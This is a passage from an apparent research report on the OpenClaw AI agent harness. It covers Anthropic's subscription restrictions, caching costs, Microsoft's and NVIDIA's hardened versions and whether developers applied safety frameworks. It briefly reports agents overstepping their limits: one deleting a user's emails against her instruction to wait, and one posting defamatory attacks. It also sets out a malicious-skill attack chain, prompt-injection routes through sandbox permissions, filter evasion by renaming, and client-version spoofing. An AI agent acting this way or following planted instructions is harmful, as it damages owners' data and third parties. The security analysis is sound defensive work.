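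Cherny's explanation was that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". He added that capacity was limited and that "we are prioritizing our customers using our products and API". In the email, Anthropic wrote that the tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". Other evidence also pointed to a shortage. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already tightened its limits on subscribers' use of Claude during peak periods.

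The announcement left it unclear whether OpenClaw was allowed to run the user's own copy of Claude Code. OpenClaw can do this with the command `claude -p`, which gives Claude Code an instruction without a person typing into it. Claude Code then logs in and calls the model itself, so OpenClaw doesn't have to impersonate another program.

Steinberger wrote on Hacker News, as steipete, that Cherny had publicly said this kind of use was allowed. In response, Steinberger had switched off OpenClaw features that used a lot of tokens, such as the heartbeat that wakes the agent at intervals. But he wrote that Anthropic still blocked parts of OpenClaw's system prompt, leaving this use in a "weird limbo" where it worked in theory but not in practice. He added that other people were getting past Anthropic's filter by renaming a few things, which he refused to do.

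On 21 April, ClawdBytes (2026) relayed OpenClaw's report that Anthropic staff had told the project this use was "allowed again". A private assurance passed on by OpenClaw was a poor way to announce a policy that affected so many paying customers. But it gave subscribers a way to run OpenClaw on their plans again within three weeks of the cut-off.

### What an always-on agent costs

Anthropic objected partly to how third-party harnesses handled prompt caching, which avoids repeating the same computation. A model has to process its whole context before it writes anything, and between calls an agent's context mostly gains new text at the end. The developer can store the results of processing the earlier context and reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same text.

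The new request has to match the old one from the beginning, and the model must reprocess everything after the first difference. A harness that put the current time at the top of its system prompt would therefore lose nearly all the benefit whenever the time changed, even if the other 99,000 tokens stayed the same.

For most of its models, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it reads from the cache. Storing the text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and storing it for an hour costs twice the normal price.

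An agent that sends a 100,000-token context 200 times a day uses 20 million input tokens daily. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million for cached text. The input price was the same for Opus 4.6 at the time of the April cut-off, according to *Anthropic API Pricing* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Morph.

Without caching: 20 × $5 = $100 a day

With 90% of the input read from the cache: (2 × $5) + (18 × $0.50) = $19 a day

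Over 30 days, the agent would cost $3,000 without caching and $570 with it. Anthropic's Max 20x plan cost $200 a month. The $3,000 and $570 estimates exclude the model's output, at $25 per million tokens, and the extra charge for writing to the cache. If the harness stored all of the uncached text for five minutes, the daily cost with caching would rise from $19 to $21.50.

A rate of 90% is realistic only if the calls come close together. An agent working through a task may call the model every few seconds, which keeps the cache from expiring. But 200 calls spread evenly over a day would be about seven minutes apart, so a five-minute cache would expire between calls. An agent that checks an inbox now and then therefore benefits little from caching unless its harness uses the longer storage, which costs extra.

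The example also doesn't show how much Anthropic was losing, because API prices presumably include a profit and subscription usage limits would have stopped some agents before they reached this volume. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, estimated that subscriptions had subsidised agents by 15 to 30 times compared with API prices. At API prices, the agent's usage in the example would cost 15 times as much as the $200 plan without caching, but just under three times as much with it. A well-written harness could therefore remove most of the subsidy without the user doing any less.

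Later prices narrow that gap. In November 2026, OpenClaw's *Anthropic* listed Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, with cached text at $0.20, a figure that also appears on Anthropic's pricing page. At those rates, the same agent would cost $80 a day without caching, or $11.60 a day ($348 a month) with it.

### The May credit and the June pause

On 13 May, Anthropic announced another scheme through its developer account on X, under which subscribers on paid plans "can claim a dedicated monthly credit for programmatic usage" from 15 June. The credit would cover `claude -p`, the Claude Agent SDK (Anthropic's toolkit for building agents) and outside apps built on the SDK. Anthropic would deduct usage from the credit at API prices. The Japanese publication gihyo.jp (2026) lists monthly credits of $20 for Pro, $100 for Max 5x and $200 for Max 20x, and $20 or $100 per person on Team plans.

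VentureBeat presented this as the return of OpenClaw to Claude subscriptions, with a catch. Unused credit would expire each month, and an agent that used up its credit would stop unless its owner had agreed to pay for extra usage. Someone who had been paying for every token since April would have benefited from the credit. But a subscriber who ran OpenClaw through `claude -p` would have lost the use of the plan's ordinary limits, which allowed far more usage than the credit did.

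Lydia Hallie of Anthropic stressed that subscribers would pay the same price per month. Theo Browne, a programmer with a popular YouTube channel, told people who used outside tools that their usage had been cut by a factor of 25 and that Anthropic was "disguising this as 'free credits'". Both could be right, since the price stayed the same while the usage it bought fell. Ben Hylak, the technology chief of the start-up Raindrop, asked how many turns $20 would buy. With a 100,000-token context at $5 per million tokens, $20 buys 40 calls without caching, or about 210 with 90% of the input cached. That is roughly one day's use of the agent in the example.

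The scheme never started. On 15 June, Anthropic added a notice to its support page *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026): "We've paused the previously-announced changes to Claude Agent SDK usage." The SDK, `claude -p` and "third-party app usage" would "still draw from your subscription limits". Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, quotes Anthropic as saying that it was reworking the plan "to better support how users build with Claude subscriptions" and would give notice before any future change.

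On 7 October, Anthropic updated the same page to announce that "Claude Max, Ultra, and Team plans now include monthly API credits". Unlike the May scheme, these credits were added on top of the existing arrangement. They pay for calls made with an API key, while SDK and `claude -p` use through a subscription login still counts against the plan's limits. The notice does not mention Pro, the $20 plan. It also no longer mentions third-party apps, and Anthropic does not say whether that omission is deliberate.

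### What a Claude subscriber can do now

The safest way to use OpenClaw with Claude is with an API key. On its legal page for Claude Code, as of November 2026, Anthropic directs people who build products on Claude to use one. Subscribers on Max, Ultra and Team plans can spend their new monthly credit this way, then pay by the token once it runs out.

A subscriber can also install Claude Code, sign in, and have OpenClaw run it. OpenClaw's manual lists this as one of two supported routes and says OpenClaw never reads or forwards Claude Code's stored login. Anthropic's support page confirms that `claude -p` counts toward the plan's limits, and its legal page allows users to sign in to "the unmodified Claude Code binary" with their own subscription, even on a platform that someone else hosts.

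Neither page mentions OpenClaw, so this permission is an inference from general rules. Anthropic also says its advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage" but does not define that phrase. Asking an agent to rearrange a few appointments probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether having one work through the night does. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce its restrictions without prior notice.

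The manual describes a third method that is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's rules. The user generates a long-lived login token with Claude Code and pastes it into OpenClaw, which can then call Anthropic's servers directly. According to the manual, those requests "advertise a Claude Code client version" because Anthropic uses the version to decide who can use newer models. This looks a lot like the spoofing that Anthropic blocked in January.

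Anthropic reserves subscription logins for "ordinary use of Claude Code and other native Anthropic applications". It also prohibits outside developers from collecting or storing users' login tokens. OpenClaw is not a native Anthropic application, so the first rule excludes it even if its developers collect no tokens because each token stays on the user's own machine. In its Agent SDK documentation, Anthropic also bars outside developers from offering a Claude login in their products without approval.

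Logging in directly may not save money anyway. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) describes signing in to Pi, another third-party harness, in July with a Claude subscription. Pi displayed a warning that Anthropic would bill the usage per token, outside the plan's limits, and the post reports that Anthropic did. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that third-party apps still drew on subscription limits. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic meant apps that go through Claude Code or its SDK, and that its April rule still applied to harnesses that log in by themselves.

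### Capacity or competition

Steinberger did not accept that capacity was the only reason for the April cut-off. He wrote on X that he and Dave Morin had tried to talk Anthropic out of it and had delayed it by a week. "Funny how timings match up," he continued, saying that Anthropic had first copied "some popular features into their closed harness" and then locked out open source.

The timing gives the charge some support. Mint's *Using OpenClaw on Claude?* lists features that Anthropic had been adding to its own products, including one that lets people message Claude Code through Telegram and Discord, much as OpenClaw users message their agents. Subscribers could use those features within their plans but had to pay by the token for the same work in OpenClaw. Cherny acknowledged part of Steinberger's complaint when he said that Anthropic was prioritising customers of its own products. Steinberger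 was working for a competitor by then.

Anthropic's earlier conduct fits the charge less well. It had blocked OpenCode in January, before OpenClaw had a large following and five weeks before OpenAI hired Steinberger, so the policy can't have begun as retaliation for either. Cherny also wrote code to make OpenClaw use the cache more efficiently, and a company trying to drive OpenClaw out would have had little reason to make it cheaper to run. He described the April decision as "more about engineering constraints". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that Steinberger called the move "sad for the ecosystem" but credited Cherny with softening its impact.

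The May scheme is better evidence that cost mattered, because it would also have applied to Anthropic's own software. A programmer who ran Claude Code from a script would have had to use the new credit, even without a third-party harness. The scheme would have separated use by a person at a keyboard from use by a program, which is roughly where the costs differ. It would still have favoured Anthropic's own interactive products, but it seems unlikely to have been designed to single out OpenClaw.

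One objection to the capacity argument is that subscriptions already had limits. If Anthropic sold a certain amount of usage, it shouldn't matter which program consumed it. A commenter in the Hacker News thread proposed a rate limit on each login and no rules about software. But Anthropic can set a generous limit because most subscribers never reach it, and agents reach it much more often. Anthropic could have lowered the limit for everybody, but that would also have restricted people who only chatted with Claude.

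The shortage of computing capacity was probably real, and Anthropic dealt with it in a way that suited its own products. Google also complained of a shortage in February and restricted access in response. OpenAI was willing to accept OpenClaw, which shows that a developer could decide otherwise, at least if it was prepared to bear the cost or had more computing power to spare. Anthropic backed down in June after securing a large new data centre, Colossus 1, though it did not link the two. VentureBeat described the data centre in May as having more than 220,000 AI chips.

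### Telemetry and misuse

Anthropic gave technical and capacity reasons for these restrictions, none of them about safety. Shihipar wrote about bugs that the company couldn't diagnose, and Cherny wrote about capacity and engineering. The April email was about strain on Anthropic's systems. OpenClaw's security failures were well known by then, so Anthropic could have made a security case. Google's Mohan called the usage malicious, but he meant that it crowded out other customers.

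Shihipar's reason comes closest to a safety argument. Claude Code can send Anthropic telemetry, which is data about how the program is running, such as error reports, but third-party harnesses don't. Shihipar raised the missing telemetry as a problem for customer support, but it could also make it harder to notice that someone is misusing an agent or that an agent is out of control.

How much harder it is to detect misuse depends on the kind of misuse. Anthropic can scan the context that any harness sends it, so it can find a request to write malware or the results of the agent's earlier actions. It can't reliably tell whether a person approved a command, whether the agent ran in a sandbox, or what happened on the machine after the last call. If Anthropic had supplied the model that deleted Summer Yue's emails, it might have seen the deletions in the context, but it would not have seen her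 running to her computer to stop them.

Spoofing makes this worse because it gives Anthropic false information about the software. A deletion that looks normal in a coding tool, where the user is probably watching, could be alarming in an unattended agent with access to a mailbox. The January block may have helped Anthropic interpret what it saw, even if that wasn't the purpose.

But missing telemetry can't explain why Anthropic steered OpenClaw users towards the API. An OpenClaw agent sends no more telemetry with an API key than with a subscription login, and it has the same permissions and can do the same damage. If Anthropic had considered OpenClaw too opaque to supply safely, it would have needed to restrict both types of access or ask for more information from the harness in exchange for access. It did neither, and charged API users by the token.

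Steinberger's account of the filter suggests that Anthropic could also recognise OpenClaw without telemetry, from the wording of its system prompt. Anthropic used this to enforce its billing rules, but a developer that can identify OpenClaw's traffic could study it for signs of hijacked agents or warn customers about a dangerous version. Although the filter was easy to fool, most owners would have had no reason to disguise their agents if being recognised didn't cost them money.

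The restrictions may still have affected safety. An owner who pays for each token has a reason to switch off the heartbeat and to notice when an agent is out of control. Keeping subscription login tokens out of third-party software also leaves fewer for malware to steal, although an API key in the same folder is just as easy to take. But Axios reported that some users were considering models they could run on their own computers to avoid usage limits. These models are often weaker than Claude, and Steinberger had warned in January that weaker models are easier to trick with prompt injection. Nobody has published figures on how many people switched, or to which models.

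## Warnings, hardened versions and competing agents from other companies

Anthropic and Google restricted OpenClaw because of the cost of serving it. Microsoft was worried instead because employees at companies that buy its security software and office tools were installing the program at work. Microsoft warned against OpenClaw in February 2026 and launched a product built on it in June. NVIDIA and several Chinese companies also built on the code, while OpenAI, Google and Meta developed agents of their own.

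### Microsoft's February warning

On 19 February, five days after Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, Microsoft's security researchers published advice for companies, *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026). They described the program as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and advised against running it on an ordinary home or office computer. They wrote that the right decision for most organisations might be not to use it.

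The researchers were concerned that OpenClaw handles code and instructions from outsiders in a single process that already has valid logins. In their example, a developer or the agent itself installs a malicious skill from ClawHub. The skill steals tokens and transcripts from OpenClaw's folder and edits the files that guide the agent's later runs. It then uses the tokens to act through the normal interfaces of the owner's online services, where its activity looks like legitimate automation. Finally, it adds a scheduled task or a new login permission to keep its access. Deleting the skill may not end the attack, so Microsoft recommended reinstalling OpenClaw regularly and rebuilding it at once if it behaved oddly.

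Companies that still wanted to try OpenClaw were advised to run it on a separate computer or virtual machine, with accounts created only for the agent and no sensitive data, and to check its saved instructions for changes. This is sound advice for a trial, but it removes most of the reason for having a personal agent. The agent could not move a dentist appointment, for example, because it would have no access to the user's real calendar.

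Microsoft also published searches that security teams could run in Microsoft Defender to find OpenClaw on company machines. The searches cover the program's last three names, skills installed on only a few machines, and agents that launch a command line or a download tool. Microsoft recommended its own products for nearly every other control too, so the advice was partly marketing, but its main recommendations, isolation and separate accounts, don't depend on those products.

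Microsoft also warned its own staff. Employees in a unit connected with AI safety sent the whole company a security review of OpenClaw, according to a report by The Information relayed by Digital Today. They concluded that OpenClaw was not a "solved version of computer use". "Computer use" is the industry's term for an AI agent operating a computer.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the best-known comment. According to Barry (2026), in *Satya Nadella Called OpenClaw a 'Virus'*, he told a Morgan Stanley audience that he considered OpenClaw innovative but couldn't release it, because people would see that as "Microsoft launching a virus". Morgan Stanley's *Microsoft’s Nadella* dates his appearance to 4 March. GeekWire later wrote that he had dismissed the technology as a security risk comparable to a virus. In Barry's milder account, his comment was about what Microsoft could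 release under its own name, and it left room for a safer version.

### China's restrictions and Chinese products

China's industry ministry warned about badly configured copies of OpenClaw in February. In March, the authorities restricted its use in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and excessive energy use.

The restrictions applied to organisations that might use the program, and did not require its developers or model suppliers to change anything. At the same time, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around OpenClaw, and investors looked for companies that might profit from what they called the "lobster trade".

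Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published guidance for people and companies that wanted to experiment with OpenClaw. IMDA found the program's built-in security limited and told users to be ready to add their own guardrails. The guidance drew on the experience of companies that had tried OpenClaw, including Microsoft and Tencent, which were both also making products from it.

By mid-March, Tencent and Zhipu had announced services based on OpenClaw, and other developers had adapted the program to DeepSeek's models and to Chinese messaging apps. Moonshot, MiniMax and Volcano Engine (the cloud business of TikTok's owner, ByteDance) made versions that run mainly in the cloud. Moving an agent to the cloud protects files stored only on the owner's computer, but not an email account the owner has connected, and the cloud company also holds the agent's sessions.

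There is little evidence that commercial versions of OpenClaw were safer than the original. Four of the five Chinese products did worse than OpenClaw in the April test of 205 attacks, although differences between the models may explain part of the gap. Tencent, whose QClaw did worst, later assigned maintainers to work on OpenClaw's security.

### How NemoClaw contains an agent

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and trains language models, instead left OpenClaw largely as it was and built an enclosure around it, called NemoClaw. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches NemoClaw, Agent Toolkit to enhance AI agents* (2026) reported that the package was launched at NVIDIA's developer conference on 16 March. NVIDIA described it as alpha-stage and told developers to expect rough edges, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia turns OpenClaw into an enterprise platform with NemoClaw*.

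NVIDIA had a commercial interest in making OpenClaw acceptable to companies. NemoClaw runs on NVIDIA's desktop machines and can use the company's Nemotron models. Runtime's *How Microsoft took on the OpenClaw fad* quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that every company in the world needed "an OpenClaw strategy".

The main component is OpenShell, an open-source program that starts OpenClaw inside a sandbox and controls what passes in and out. NVIDIA argues that an agent with full access and built-in guardrails is left to enforce its own limits. OpenShell enforces its rules from outside the agent, so the model should not be able to switch them off even if it follows a deceptive instruction. NVIDIA compares this to how a web browser isolates tabs from one another, whatever the pages in them contain.

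NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, which describes the October 2026 version of NemoClaw, lists five layers of control, covering the network, files, running programs, access to the gateway, and calls to the model.

The agent starts in a sandbox where it can write only to its own workspace and a few temporary locations. It can also read some system folders. It can't access the owner's other documents unless the owner puts them in the sandbox. Other limits stop it from gaining administrator rights or starting so many programs that the machine freezes.

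The agent has to call a model to decide what to do, and this normally requires an API key. With most of the large providers, NemoClaw gives the agent a placeholder key. OpenShell swaps in the real key when a request leaves the sandbox for an approved address, so the agent never has it. Claude subscribers get less protection. As a separate exception, NVIDIA lets them run Claude Code inside the sandbox with its own login, but tells them not to use that route to supply NemoClaw's model.

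Next the agent tries to open the clinic's booking page. The sandbox blocks any connection that the owner's policy doesn't list. The clinic isn't listed, so OpenShell shows the owner the address and the program that tried to reach it. If the owner approves, the agent can connect to that address without asking again. NVIDIA warns that the approval lasts until the owner destroys the sandbox and creates a new one.

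A rule can limit access to a website to a named program, so that the standard tool for fetching code can reach GitHub but a script written by the agent cannot. OpenShell uses the operating system to identify the program that is actually running, then computes a hash, a short code based on the file's contents. If someone replaces the program while the sandbox is running, the hash no longer matches and OpenShell blocks the connection.

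A rule can also specify what kind of request the program may make. Web requests that only read data normally use the GET method, while those that send or change data use others, such as POST and DELETE. An owner could therefore let the agent read from a service without letting it write there. But OpenShell has to decrypt the traffic to check the method, and it doesn't decrypt some connections. For those, it checks only the destination and the program, so the agent can send anything through them.

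NVIDIA also included a privacy router, which can send sensitive material to a local model and other work to models such as Claude or GPT. This reduces what outside companies see. The local model may be weaker, though, which could make the agent more vulnerable to prompt injection.

### What NemoClaw would and would not have stopped

NemoClaw would have been most effective against the theft of model keys. The ClawHavoc skills looked for the unencrypted file that held these keys, but in a NemoClaw sandbox they would have found only the placeholder for any key managed by OpenShell. Sending data to an unknown server would have triggered a request for approval. The skills that mined cryptocurrency or joined botnets also needed outside connections, so the default rules would probably have exposed them.

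NemoClaw would not have kept malicious skills out. According to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, ClawHub is an approved address by default, and the agent may download from it and send data to it. A skill from ClawHub can use everything the owner has allowed in the sandbox. NemoClaw also cannot help if ordinary malware infects the computer outside the sandbox, as in the infostealer case Hudson Rock reported.

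NemoClaw would have made gateways left open without a password less likely, because it requires each browser or device to pair before connecting. NVIDIA also recommends reaching a remote agent through an encrypted tunnel instead of opening it to the internet. The one-click takeover might still have worked, because it stole a token through the owner's browser, but the attacker would have controlled a sandboxed agent, not the whole computer.

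In the incidents without an attacker, OpenShell's protection would have depended on the permissions the owner chose. Jack Luo's agent would have needed his approval to reach the dating site, unless he had already allowed it. If Summer Yue's mail service had worked with OpenShell's method rules, a read-only rule would have stopped the agent from deleting her emails, even after it lost her instruction to wait. If she had allowed it to change the mailbox, it could still have deleted them, as it did.

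NemoClaw would not have stopped the attack on Scott Shambaugh if the operator had enabled GitHub access, which an agent needs to contribute code. NVIDIA's GitHub preset lets an agent both read and write. OpenShell can check whether the agent is posting to an approved site, but not whether the post is defamatory.

Prompt injection is outside NemoClaw's scope. NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope* explains that the company leaves all application-level security to OpenClaw. It says OpenClaw detects and neutralises injection attempts before they reach the agent, partly by matching known phrases. OpenClaw's maintainers make much weaker claims about these defences.

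*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), a paper comparing defences for OpenClaw, reports that NemoClaw doesn't separate instructions from data or track information as it moves between tools. Suppose an email from a stranger contains an instruction to copy a private note into a message to the clinic. The agent has permission to read the note and to write to the clinic, so OpenShell allows each step. It can't detect that the instruction came from a stranger.

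### How firm the sandbox is

NVIDIA's basic rules are strict, but during installation the owner chooses a tier that adds permissions. The default tier, Balanced, lets the agent download software from several public libraries, though NVIDIA acknowledges that packages from these libraries may contain malicious code. The stricter tier, Restricted, does not include access to these libraries. NVIDIA recommends it for agents that are always on, which is how many people use OpenClaw.

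The loosest tier, Personal, lets any program in the sandbox connect to nearly any address through the two ports that web traffic uses, with no approval and no inspection of what it sends. NVIDIA advises using it only with "trusted prompts and data". An agent that reads its owner's email can't meet that condition, because anyone can send an email. The tier still protects files outside the sandbox and keys that OpenShell manages, but a planted instruction could make the agent send the contents of the workspace to nearly any address.

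Some defaults have become stricter. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) shows that in April the approved list included GitHub, Anthropic's API and Telegram. By October, the basic list no longer included GitHub or any messaging service, so owners had to add them.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, a paper from June 2026, compared OpenClaw with NemoClaw and with SeClaw, a version designed mainly for security. The paper reports that NemoClaw had only a small overall effect, within a few percentage points. It attributes this to NemoClaw separating the agent from other parts of the system without confining each action that a skill takes.

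They also listed 11 defences for agents of this kind. SeClaw implemented eight of them at least partly, and none of the 11 was fully in place on all three platforms. None of the platforms required skills to be digitally signed, which would let the program confirm who had published a skill and that nobody had altered it since.

This kind of success rate may understate the value of a sandbox, which can greatly reduce the damage from an attack without stopping it. If a malicious skill destroys every file it can reach, the attack counts as a success whether it destroyed a disposable workspace or the owner's family photographs.

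The researchers credited NemoClaw with running the gateway and the agent's tools under different user accounts, so that one could not easily interfere with the other. But according to NVIDIA's October documentation, both now share one account when OpenShell manages the set-up. NVIDIA lists this as a known limitation because the agent could stop or imitate the other processes. Owners who need separate accounts have to run NemoClaw outside OpenShell and lose the sandbox, which is NemoClaw's main attraction.

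In March, NVIDIA said that an agent could not override OpenShell's constraints "even if compromised". That describes the design's aim, which a bug can still defeat. The worst flaw that Cyera disclosed in April let an attacker write files outside OpenShell's sandbox. It has since been fixed.

NemoClaw partly addresses the IBM researchers' main objection, that OpenClaw's agent can rewrite the settings meant to restrain it. The agent can still change OpenClaw's settings, and NVIDIA warns owners not to rely on them as a barrier. But the agent should not be able to change OpenShell's network rules, which stay outside the sandbox. The owner has to keep those rules narrow and read each request before approving it. NVIDIA admits that constant approval requests turn the owner into a babysitter.

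NVIDIA's documentation for NemoClaw is about permissions and containment. It rates model providers on trust and cost, and gives NVIDIA's own service, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same "high" rating for trust. These ratings are unrelated to the capability thresholds in a safety framework.

### From ClawPilot to Scout

Microsoft began work on its own version while its security team was still telling customers to avoid OpenClaw. Omar Shahine, a Microsoft vice president who had been using OpenClaw at home, demonstrated an assistant built on it to colleagues on 26 February, one week after the Defender team's warning. GeekWire reports that by 31 March he had a new job bringing OpenClaw and personal agents to Microsoft 365, the company's office software. The effort was called Project Lobster.

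His team built a desktop program, ClawPilot, for employees to test. On 1 May it had more than 3,000 daily users inside Microsoft, up from 100 a week earlier. Barry gives a lower figure of over 1,000 employees for the internal test and says Nadella was one of them.

On 2 June, Microsoft (2026) announced the resulting product, Scout, an always-on agent "powered by OpenClaw open-source technology". Scout works with the user's email, calendar, chats and files, and a desktop app also gives it access to the browser and other resources on the computer. Microsoft first offered it as an experiment to a limited group of business customers. Their administrators had to set a policy for Scout before anyone could install it.

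The biggest change is that each agent gets its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing company logins. An OpenClaw agent usually acts through its owner's accounts, whereas Scout's actions appear in the records under the agent's name. Shahine told Runtime that a company's IT department can audit and search an agent's activity as it would a person's.

Microsoft also limits each credential to the task at hand and removes credentials from logs. Scout can reach only the services the company has approved. If the company has labelled a document confidential, Microsoft's data protection software applies the same rules to the agent as to an employee and can block a message before the agent sends it.

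Accounts differ on how much Scout can do without asking. Shahine told Runtime that the user must approve every "write" operation, meaning any step where Scout takes an action. Microsoft wrote in its launch post only that sensitive actions "can require a human to sign off". An agent allowed to archive emails without approval could repeat what happened to Yue. The accounts may differ because the post describes what an administrator can configure, while Shahine described how the first release worked.

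Zbyněk Sopuch, the technology chief of the data security firm Safetica, told Barry that the reversal showed competitive pressure "will almost always win in the end". Microsoft went from warning to launch in under four months, which partly supports his view. But Scout includes many of the safeguards in the February guidance, such as a dedicated identity, narrow permissions and monitoring.

Scout also departs from Microsoft's February guidance, which told companies to give OpenClaw only non-sensitive data and keep it off everyday computers. Scout is meant to read a worker's real email and files, and it can run on the worker's own desktop. Microsoft evidently judged that its identity and access controls made up for the added risk. Those controls would limit the damage from an injected instruction and leave a record of it, but an instruction hidden in an email could still influence a model that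 reads the inbox all day.

Leaked planning documents suggest that Microsoft also wanted people to rely heavily on Scout. According to Barry, who cites 404 Media, the first phase of the plan was titled "Make people addicted". One employee called the wording very troubling, while another thought most technology companies want the same thing but rarely write it down. Sopuch made the more practical objection that heavier use of an agent puts more data at risk.

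Microsoft said it would also contribute code to OpenClaw that lets an organisation check its OpenClaw settings against its own security rules. The code would be available to people who don't buy Scout, and it could help with the problem IBM's researchers described, in which one setting silently overrides another.

Microsoft's launch post describes Scout's safeguards as "enterprise-grade security and controls" and does not cite a safety framework. The safeguards resemble the controls companies already use for their staff.

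The table compares the two hardened versions with OpenClaw as most people first used it.

| | OpenClaw with default settings | NemoClaw | Microsoft Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | The owner's computer or rented server, without a sandbox | A sandbox on the owner's computer or a server | Microsoft's cloud, the web and a desktop app |
| Who holds the credentials | OpenClaw, in files on the owner's machine | OpenShell holds most model keys outside the sandbox; the owner may put other logins inside | Microsoft's Entra system, under the agent's own identity |
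| What needs approval | Messages from strangers, but not commands | Connections to unlisted addresses, except ordinary web ports in the Personal tier | Every action that changes something, according to Shahine |
| Who can stop it | Whoever controls the machine | The owner, by blocking connections or destroying the sandbox | The user and the company's administrators |

A model developer can also temporarily stop any of these agents by refusing its requests, but the owner of an OpenClaw or NemoClaw agent can then switch to another model.

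### First-party agents and Moltbook

OpenAI's dots, Google's Gemini Spark and Meta's Muse agent come from companies that train their own models. In February, Google suspended some customers on its Ultra plan for running OpenClaw on their plans. By June, Ultra subscribers in the US could use Google's own always-on agent, Gemini Spark, which Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) describes as very similar to Scout, except that Scout uses OpenClaw.

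Anthropic added similar abilities to its existing products, letting subscribers message Claude Code from Telegram or Discord. Microsoft used the technology behind Anthropic's Cowork for an assistant that works inside the Office programs. Shahine told GeekWire that this assistant could not work around the clock with access to a person's whole life, for example to order dinner for someone stuck in meetings. Its narrower access also gives an attacker less to exploit.

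A developer that runs its own agent on its own servers can fix a flaw for everyone at once, which Steinberger could not do for copies of OpenClaw already on people's machines. It can also test the model with the tools and permissions customers will have and publish the results in a system card, which no developer could do for every possible OpenClaw installation.

A company may not use this control well, as the April test of Moonshot's KimiClaw showed. Users also lose the freedom to change models, which FitzGerald had praised in OpenClaw.

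Meta also bought Moltbook, the social network for agents. Zuckerberg had failed to hire Steinberger, and Moltbook gave Meta a different position in the same market. Microsoft's February guidance had singled out the site as a danger because agents read it on a schedule.

Unlike OpenClaw's maintainers and the model developers, the owner of such a site can remove a planted instruction before thousands of agents read it and suspend the account that posted it. But the site's owner can't see what an agent does afterwards on its user's computer, so would have trouble telling which posts had worked.

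## Whether any developer applied its safety framework

Microsoft and NVIDIA responded to OpenClaw with sandboxes, separate logins and narrower permissions, which are ordinary computer security tools. The companies that trained the models also had safety frameworks. A developer that applied one to OpenClaw would probably have reported its assessment in a system card or risk report.

No known document from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, up to November 2026, describes an assessment of OpenClaw under the company's safety framework. The claim that none of them made one is well supported for the text of Anthropic's policy, but unverified for the other four companies' frameworks and for Anthropic's risk reports. The one clear example of such an assessment comes from a research institute in China.

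### What the developers published

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February, four weeks after the company's email to Steinberger. It does not mention OpenClaw and sets no rules for harnesses made by others. It recommends controls on "third-party applications", but the term refers to software on a developer's own systems that could help a thief steal model weights.

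Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July and kept the same main sections as in February. Anthropic's summaries of the two April revisions mainly cover research goals and outside review of its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

In its system cards, Anthropic reported resistance to prompt injection separately from the tests it ran under the policy. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, it listed three subjects for those tests: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and severe misalignment, meaning a model that pursues harmful aims of its own. In the card for Mythos 5, it put resistance to prompt injection under "agentic safety", where the model had the best result yet on an outside test by the security company Gray Swan. Better resistance would help an OpenClaw user, but Anthropic did not present it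 as a safeguard that a threshold required.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on criminals and spies who had tried to misuse Claude, lists prompt injection of OpenClaw installations among the methods of opportunistic hackers. Anthropic disrupted the operations the report describes, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence with the authorities. It handles this kind of enforcement against misuse through its usage policy.

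OpenAI's system cards have a similar division. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), dated 23 April, includes tests of whether the model avoids accidentally destroying data and asks for confirmation while operating a computer. Summer Yue's agent failed in this way. But OpenAI placed the tests in the card's general safety section. They measure how carefully a model behaves, whereas a capability threshold concerns what it can do.

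The exception is Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published on 15 February, includes a risk assessment of OpenClaw agents on Moltbook. The researchers tested whether agents that changed their own settings after reading other agents' posts became easier to attack. They placed the experiment under uncontrolled AI research and development, one of the risks in the laboratory's framework, and concluded that taking part in Moltbook "may not lead to degradation of safety performance".

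This was a framework-based assessment of OpenClaw that appeared within three weeks of Moltbook's launch. But it was not a developer's decision about its own product, because the laboratory had made none of the 13 models in the wider assessment and could not change the terms on which OpenClaw users got them.

A later framework comes closer to covering new harnesses. In November, Z.AI, which makes AutoClaw, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide for models whose weights anyone can download. It recommends testing a model again after a material change in its "tool-use and agent capabilities". A popular new harness could count as such a change, but the other changes listed, such as new training data, are ones the developer makes itself.

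### The thresholds in February 2026

Most of the early damage came before Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect. Version 2.2, from May 2025, still applied during the renamings, the ClawHavoc campaign and the attack on Scott Shambaugh. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI explains that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

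The older policy could have taken new harnesses into account. Since October 2024, Anthropic had tied full reassessments to a fourfold increase in effective computing power or to six months of accumulated improvements made after training, which can include better tools and harnesses. But a reassessment would still have been about the thresholds for catastrophic harm, and OpenClaw's surge in popularity during one week of January would not have triggered one by itself.

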